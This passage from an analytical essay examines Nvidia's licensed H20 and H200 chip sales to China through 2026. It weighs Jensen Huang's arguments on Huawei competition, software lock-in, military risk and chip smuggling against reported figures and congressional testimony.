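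Huang knew this could happen again with the H200. On 3 December 2025, after meeting Trump, he told reporters he was unsure whether Beijing would let companies buy the chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025). He travelled to China with Trump in May 2026 for a summit that brought no clear result on chips. Afterwards he said the Chinese government had to decide how far to protect its market, and predicted that "the market will open over time", as The Financial News' *Jensen Huang Says China Will Eventually Open Its AI Chip Market* (2026) reported.

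### Approvals, shipments and revenue

A licence permits Nvidia to sell chips to China, but no one there has to order them, and Nvidia earns nothing until a sale goes through. The figures for licences, orders and completed sales differ widely.

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| US approvals | Licences for some customers from August 2025 | Nearly 580,000 chips |
| Shipments | None by late August 2025, few afterwards | "Very few" by July 2026, more in the autumn |
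| Nvidia's revenue under the licences | About $50 million by late October 2025 | $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| US government's share | Nothing from Nvidia | 25% tariff on import |

The $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper-generation data-centre products, including the H20, but the H200 probably accounts for nearly all of it.

The Commerce Department cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, so Washington was not what held up sales in 2026. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. The figure of nearly 580,000 chips comes from files that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026, which Cameron describes.

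Yet on 14 July 2026 Kessler told the same committee that "very few shipments" had taken place under the licences. He called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Kessler had an interest in playing down the number before sceptical lawmakers, but his account is plausible because Nvidia's customers had no obvious way to take delivery while Beijing withheld consent.

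Nvidia's reported revenue from China, including Hong Kong, is a poor measure of its licensed AI chip sales. It covers direct customers with headquarters in China, whose own customers and delivery addresses may be elsewhere. Nvidia reported $7.9 billion of this revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026. In the same quarter of 2025, it reported $4.0 billion even though it sold no H20s to customers based in China.

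Deliveries picked up in the autumn. Reuters reported in November that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. According to AsiaOne, Reuters also reported that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with the others. It is slightly larger than the total the United States had approved, though both numbers are rounded and the licence files may have been out of date. The $2.4 billion also cannot cover most of those chips, because the price would then be about $4,000 each. The pending H20 orders of early 2025 were worth about $12,000 a chip, and the H200 is much more powerful. If ten approved companies had each received 10,000 chips, the revenue would be $24,000 a chip, which is more believable. Nvidia had probably been paid for, or at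 least had booked revenue from, only a fraction of the chips the government had licensed.

The sales were still small for Nvidia. The $2.4 billion equals about 2.5% of the company's total revenue in the previous quarter, whereas the H20 had supplied about a tenth of revenue in the quarter when it was restricted. The tariff on $2.4 billion would be $600 million if customs officers valued the chips at their sale price. The Treasury may have collected less if importers declared a lower value, or more if the chips in Hong Kong had also come through the United States.

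### The halt of November 2026

On 17 November 2026 Kress, interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, AsiaOne reported.

China's import restrictions are the most likely reason Nvidia stopped shipping. They were in place before Huang resigned, and Nvidia had little reason to send more chips while hundreds of thousands were stuck in Hong Kong. But some Chinese buyers had been receiving chips, so the restrictions do not fully explain why Nvidia stopped altogether. The company was also under pressure in the US. New export rules had come out the day before the announcement, and on the day itself Nvidia unveiled a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls, according to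 Technopolis News. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". The board may have decided that the remaining sales were not worth the political risk, especially while Congress was investigating smuggling.

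Huang returned as chief executive later that month, but by 7 December there was no public sign of chip sales to China resuming. Testifying on 1 December, he spoke of "the China market that we have left behind" and put it at about $100 billion a year.

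## Do Huang's arguments for selling to China hold up?

Huang's case starts with the size of the Chinese market, which he put at $50 billion on an earnings call in May 2025 and described as "effectively closed to U.S. industry". ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) noted that Nvidia had a financial incentive to say so. But Huang argued that the United States would lose along with Nvidia, and that claim can be checked separately from his motives.

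### Does a ban help Huawei?

Huang set out this argument most fully in his talk at CSIS on 3 December 2025. He said supporters of export limits had expected them to set back China's AI industry, and that this "absolutely has not happened". He said Chinese chip production was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20% to 30%. He argued that without Nvidia, Huawei would have a huge home market to itself and could use that scale to sell abroad, as it had done with 5G telephone equipment.

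Nvidia's share of the Chinese market did fall. Huang said in May 2025 that it had dropped from about 95% to 50% in four years, and by October he said it was zero. Zero is wrong for 2025 as a whole, since the research firm IDC put Nvidia at about 55% of the AI accelerator cards shipped in China that year. IDC put Huawei at about a fifth, or roughly 800,000 cards, which implies roughly 2 million for Nvidia. That count must include many lesser cards, because the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold before the restriction comes to fewer than 400,000 at about $12,000 each. Zero is closer to the truth for sales of Nvidia's better chips late in the year, excluding smuggled ones.

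Some of Nvidia's lost business did go to Chinese rivals. Cambricon, a smaller chip designer, reported that its revenue for the first half of 2025 had risen more than fortyfold, but only to about $400 million, less than a tenth of what Nvidia made from H20s in a single quarter.

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei can make differ. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 that year, but IDC later put its shipments at four times that number. The gap may arise partly because the two figures count different products, and partly because Huawei shipped stockpiled chips that TSMC had made for it through an intermediary.

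The case that Nvidia faces serious competition from Huawei is stronger for the H20 than for the H200. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 780 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, five times the H20's speed, with about 80% of the H20's memory bandwidth. On those figures, Huang could fairly say that the H20 was competing with a serious Chinese product. The H200 is faster than the 910C and has more memory bandwidth, so selling it gives Chinese companies something Huawei can't yet supply.

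Huang said that with China doubling each year it "doesn't take long to catch up". How long depends on the starting point and on how fast Nvidia grows. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei would make about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025. If Huawei doubles its output every year and Nvidia grows by 25%, the time to catch up is

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{\ln(2/1.25)} \approx 6.4 \text{ years}$$

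But Nvidia was growing much faster than that. Its revenue in the quarter of the H20 write-down was 69% higher than a year before, and at that rate Huawei would need almost 18 years. Revenue is only a rough stand-in for computing power, and neither company will grow at a constant rate for that long. Still, Huang's conclusion depends heavily on comparing Huawei with the average chipmaker instead of with Nvidia. The Council expected Huawei's output to fall to about 2% of Nvidia's by 2027. Huang himself told the CSIS audience that American chips were "generations ahead".

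I think the main weakness in his argument is about supply.

If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold to Alibaba takes no sale away from Huawei and adds to China's computing power. Huawei's output depends on access to chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, and the United States restricts both. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead. Washington can keep those controls whether or not Nvidia sells to China. Huang's argument becomes stronger if Huawei overcomes its production limits, because Nvidia would then compete for customers that Huawei could serve.

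Beijing would almost certainly have backed Huawei even without the American limits on AI chips. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend data-centre chip in 2018, four years before the limits began. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 and H200 to China, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them. The limits probably sped up the shift to Chinese chips by forcing companies that preferred Nvidia to try them, but nobody can measure by how much.

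Some members of Congress suspect that Alice Huang influenced Jensen Huang's views. She is a Megaspeed executive, unrelated to him, with whom he had an affair and whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Moolenaar said he wanted to know how she had "influenced Nvidia's philosophy". Huang testified that she never lobbied him to oppose tighter controls, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). The dates support him, since he told the Financial Times in May 2023 that China would build its own chips if it could not buy American ones, and he testified that he met her at the end of that year.

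### Does it matter whose software Chinese developers use?

Huang's second argument is that the United States gains when the world's developers build on American technology. He told the CSIS audience that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese and that China is well ahead in open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. If those researchers have to build their own chips and software, he said, they will export all of it. Developers elsewhere who use Chinese models might then find that those models run best on Chinese chips.

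His argument relies on software lock-in. Most AI researchers write their programs in a toolkit such as PyTorch. To multiply two large tables of numbers on an Nvidia chip, PyTorch calls a routine tuned for that hardware from CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. On a Huawei chip, PyTorch has to call a routine from Huawei's platform, CANN, instead.

Switching chips can be fairly easy for common operations. It is harder for the custom code that a laboratory writes to make its models faster, and for the code that coordinates thousands of chips. Engineers have to rewrite much of this code, check that the results still match, and track down faults that may appear only after weeks of training. DeepSeek wrote parts of its system in Nvidia's low-level instructions to get more out of its H800s, and that work is useless on a Huawei chip. Lock-in also grows with the number of users, because each developer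 who publishes code for Nvidia chips gives other developers a reason to buy them.

DeepSeek's experience in 2025 suggests that switching away from Nvidia is hard. In August, the Financial Times reported that the company had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training. It still planned to use Huawei chips for inference, which is easier to move to different hardware.

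Critics reply that Chinese companies can train better models on Nvidia chips while their engineers prepare to switch to Huawei's, and that the sale gives Washington no way to stop them from doing both. The largest companies are the best able to switch. Google trains its models on its own chips, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which the Commerce Department cleared to buy H200s, have the money and engineers to do something similar. Universities and small companies are more locked in, but they were not the main customers for these chips.

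Chinese dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage only if Washington might one day cut off the supply, but a Chinese company that expects a cutoff has good reason to prepare for it. The H20 restriction of April 2025 gave every Chinese buyer reason to prepare.

Chinese developers also still rely on American technology more than Huang suggested. At the Senate hearing in December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, cited reports that they were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix). Developers who rent Nvidia chips abroad still write for CUDA, which weakens Huang's claim that the United States had "evacuated" the market. Scott wanted to stop the practice, however, and Huang's argument would be stronger if Congress did so.

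Huang is therefore right that switching is costly and that a ban gives Chinese companies a reason to switch sooner. His claim that continued sales would keep them using American technology is a forecast, and Beijing's behaviour since 2025 counts against it.

### How much military risk do the permitted chips carry?

In a CNN interview in July 2025, Huang said Americans did not need to worry about China's military using Nvidia chips. He argued that the military could not rely on technology that Washington might cut off at any time, and that China already had plenty of computing power. At the Senate hearing, he added that American companies should be free to sell older generations of chips abroad where the government allows it. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama, called that position "totally unacceptable".

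The Chinese military's purchases contradict the first part of his argument. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined the military's procurement records from 2020 and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by Nvidia and other American companies. Those records predate the export limits, and the military may have become more cautious since. But Reuters found in early 2024 that Chinese military bodies and state research institutes had continued to buy small batches of restricted Nvidia chips.

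The small size of the batches partly supports Huang's argument, because export rules are unlikely to keep a few dozen chips from a determined army, and many military uses need no more than that. The stronger argument against the sales concerns large AI models, which need many thousands of chips and can help with cyberattacks and intelligence analysis as well as commercial work.

Moolenaar made that case in a July 2025 letter to Lutnick, arguing that the H20 was far better for inference than anything China could make itself and that selling it would substantially help Chinese AI development. His committee had already reported that DeepSeek had access to tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, including H20s. DeepSeek's reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, so running them takes a lot of memory bandwidth, which the H20 provides.

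In January 2026 Moolenaar added that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently, and that the Chinese military later used those models. He acknowledged that there was no public sign of military use when Nvidia helped. His evidence shows how commercial support can benefit an army, but it concerns the H800, a chip Nvidia had sold legally. Nvidia replied that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military and that it would make no sense for an army to depend on American ones.

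That reply is hard to reconcile with the rest of Nvidia's case. If China has chips to spare, it is not clear why it would be a $50 billion market for Nvidia. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad also suggests a shortage. But Beijing kept hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong, so its leaders evidently thought they could manage without them for a while.

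Warren went further at the Senate hearing, saying Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, some of them to "Chinese military companies" (Decoding Fox News (2026), in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). The Pentagon keeps a list by that name, and in January 2025 it added Tencent, which has bought H20s. Tencent disputes the listing. Sales to a listed company are a reason for concern, but they don't show that China's military used the chips.

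Security specialists from both parties' administrations shared the broader worry. In July 2025 Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, joined other former officials and experts in asking Lutnick to reverse the H20 decision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is overstated, since companies mostly use these chips for ordinary commercial work. Anthropic also has commercial interests on both sides of the issue. It competes with Chinese AI companies and with Chinese buyers for computing power, but Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it.

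Huang was much less certain under oath. He told the House committees that he was not aware of the Chinese military using Nvidia chips and that he would defer to the government on military uses of his technology, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). When Andy Kim, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, asked him about companies that rent out computing power, Huang replied that the renters were not his customers and that "knowing your end users is a real problem". That is a reasonable description of the industry, but it leaves little basis for his 2025 reassurance.

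But Huang did not become more cautious about sales. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, when he was asked in the House interview about Blackwell chips, which remain off limits, he said selling them to China would be good for America. The argument that permitted chips are safe because they are old does not apply to Blackwell, and it is weak even for the H200, which is old only by American standards.

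### Was there "no evidence" of chip diversion?

Huang's statements on chip diversion, the movement of controlled chips to forbidden buyers or countries, can be judged without a forecast. On 17 May 2025 he told Bloomberg News in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He argued that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack, and that Nvidia's customers monitored themselves because they wanted to keep buying (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*).

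The weight is accurate but proves little, because Nvidia's customers also sell its chips in much smaller machines. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, and a freight company can ship it under a false description like any other cargo.

Evidence of diversion was also public by then. Singapore had charged three men in February 2025 with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and Droulers mentioned the Singapore investigation in the same article. The month Huang made his remark, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its block list in June. Nvidia says it never received a formal government warning about Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Huang testified that he learned of the block only afterwards and did not know the reason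 for it.

Huang was still joking about smuggling that December. "I really would love to see it," he said at CSIS, adding that smugglers would need to fill a football field with the machines to run a data centre. Five days later, the Justice Department announced a case, in which one defendant had already pleaded guilty, involving $160 million of H100s and H200s that smugglers had exported or tried to export. The same day, Trump cleared the H200 for sale to China.

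In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a server maker and Nvidia customer, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI servers into China. Warren and Banks then asked whether Huang's remarks had influenced officials deciding on Nvidia's licences, according to a news report posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). In June a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cited the $160 million case and $510 million in diverted servers, and said the allegations undermined Huang's "no evidence" claim and his claim that Nvidia's market share in China had "dropped to zero".

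These cases show that diversion happened, but not its full scale. At about $24,000 a chip, the likely price of a licensed H200, $160 million would buy fewer than 7,000. The total number of smuggled chips is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

Nvidia has a better argument than Huang's denial. It says that building data centres from smuggled products is a losing proposition because Nvidia provides no service or support for them (Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*). The lack of support probably raises the cost of smuggling, but the buyers evidently found the chips worth having anyway.

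Huang changed his position under oath. In the House interview on 1 December 2026, he repeatedly declined to say whether he stood by his earlier denials, then said he did not deny the reports of smuggling. He told the committees there were "too many points of leakages" between Nvidia and the final user. When Scott asked him two days later whether smuggling was taking place, he replied, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

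In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never knowingly supplied restricted chips to a buyer who was passing them on to China or planned to. He also told senators that he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers do not send chips there, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. The Super Micro charges make that confidence hard to share, though prosecutors still have to prove them. Nvidia may well have complied with the law, but Huang's 2025 statement that there was no evidence of diversion was false when he made it. His sworn answers do not establish whether he knew it was false.
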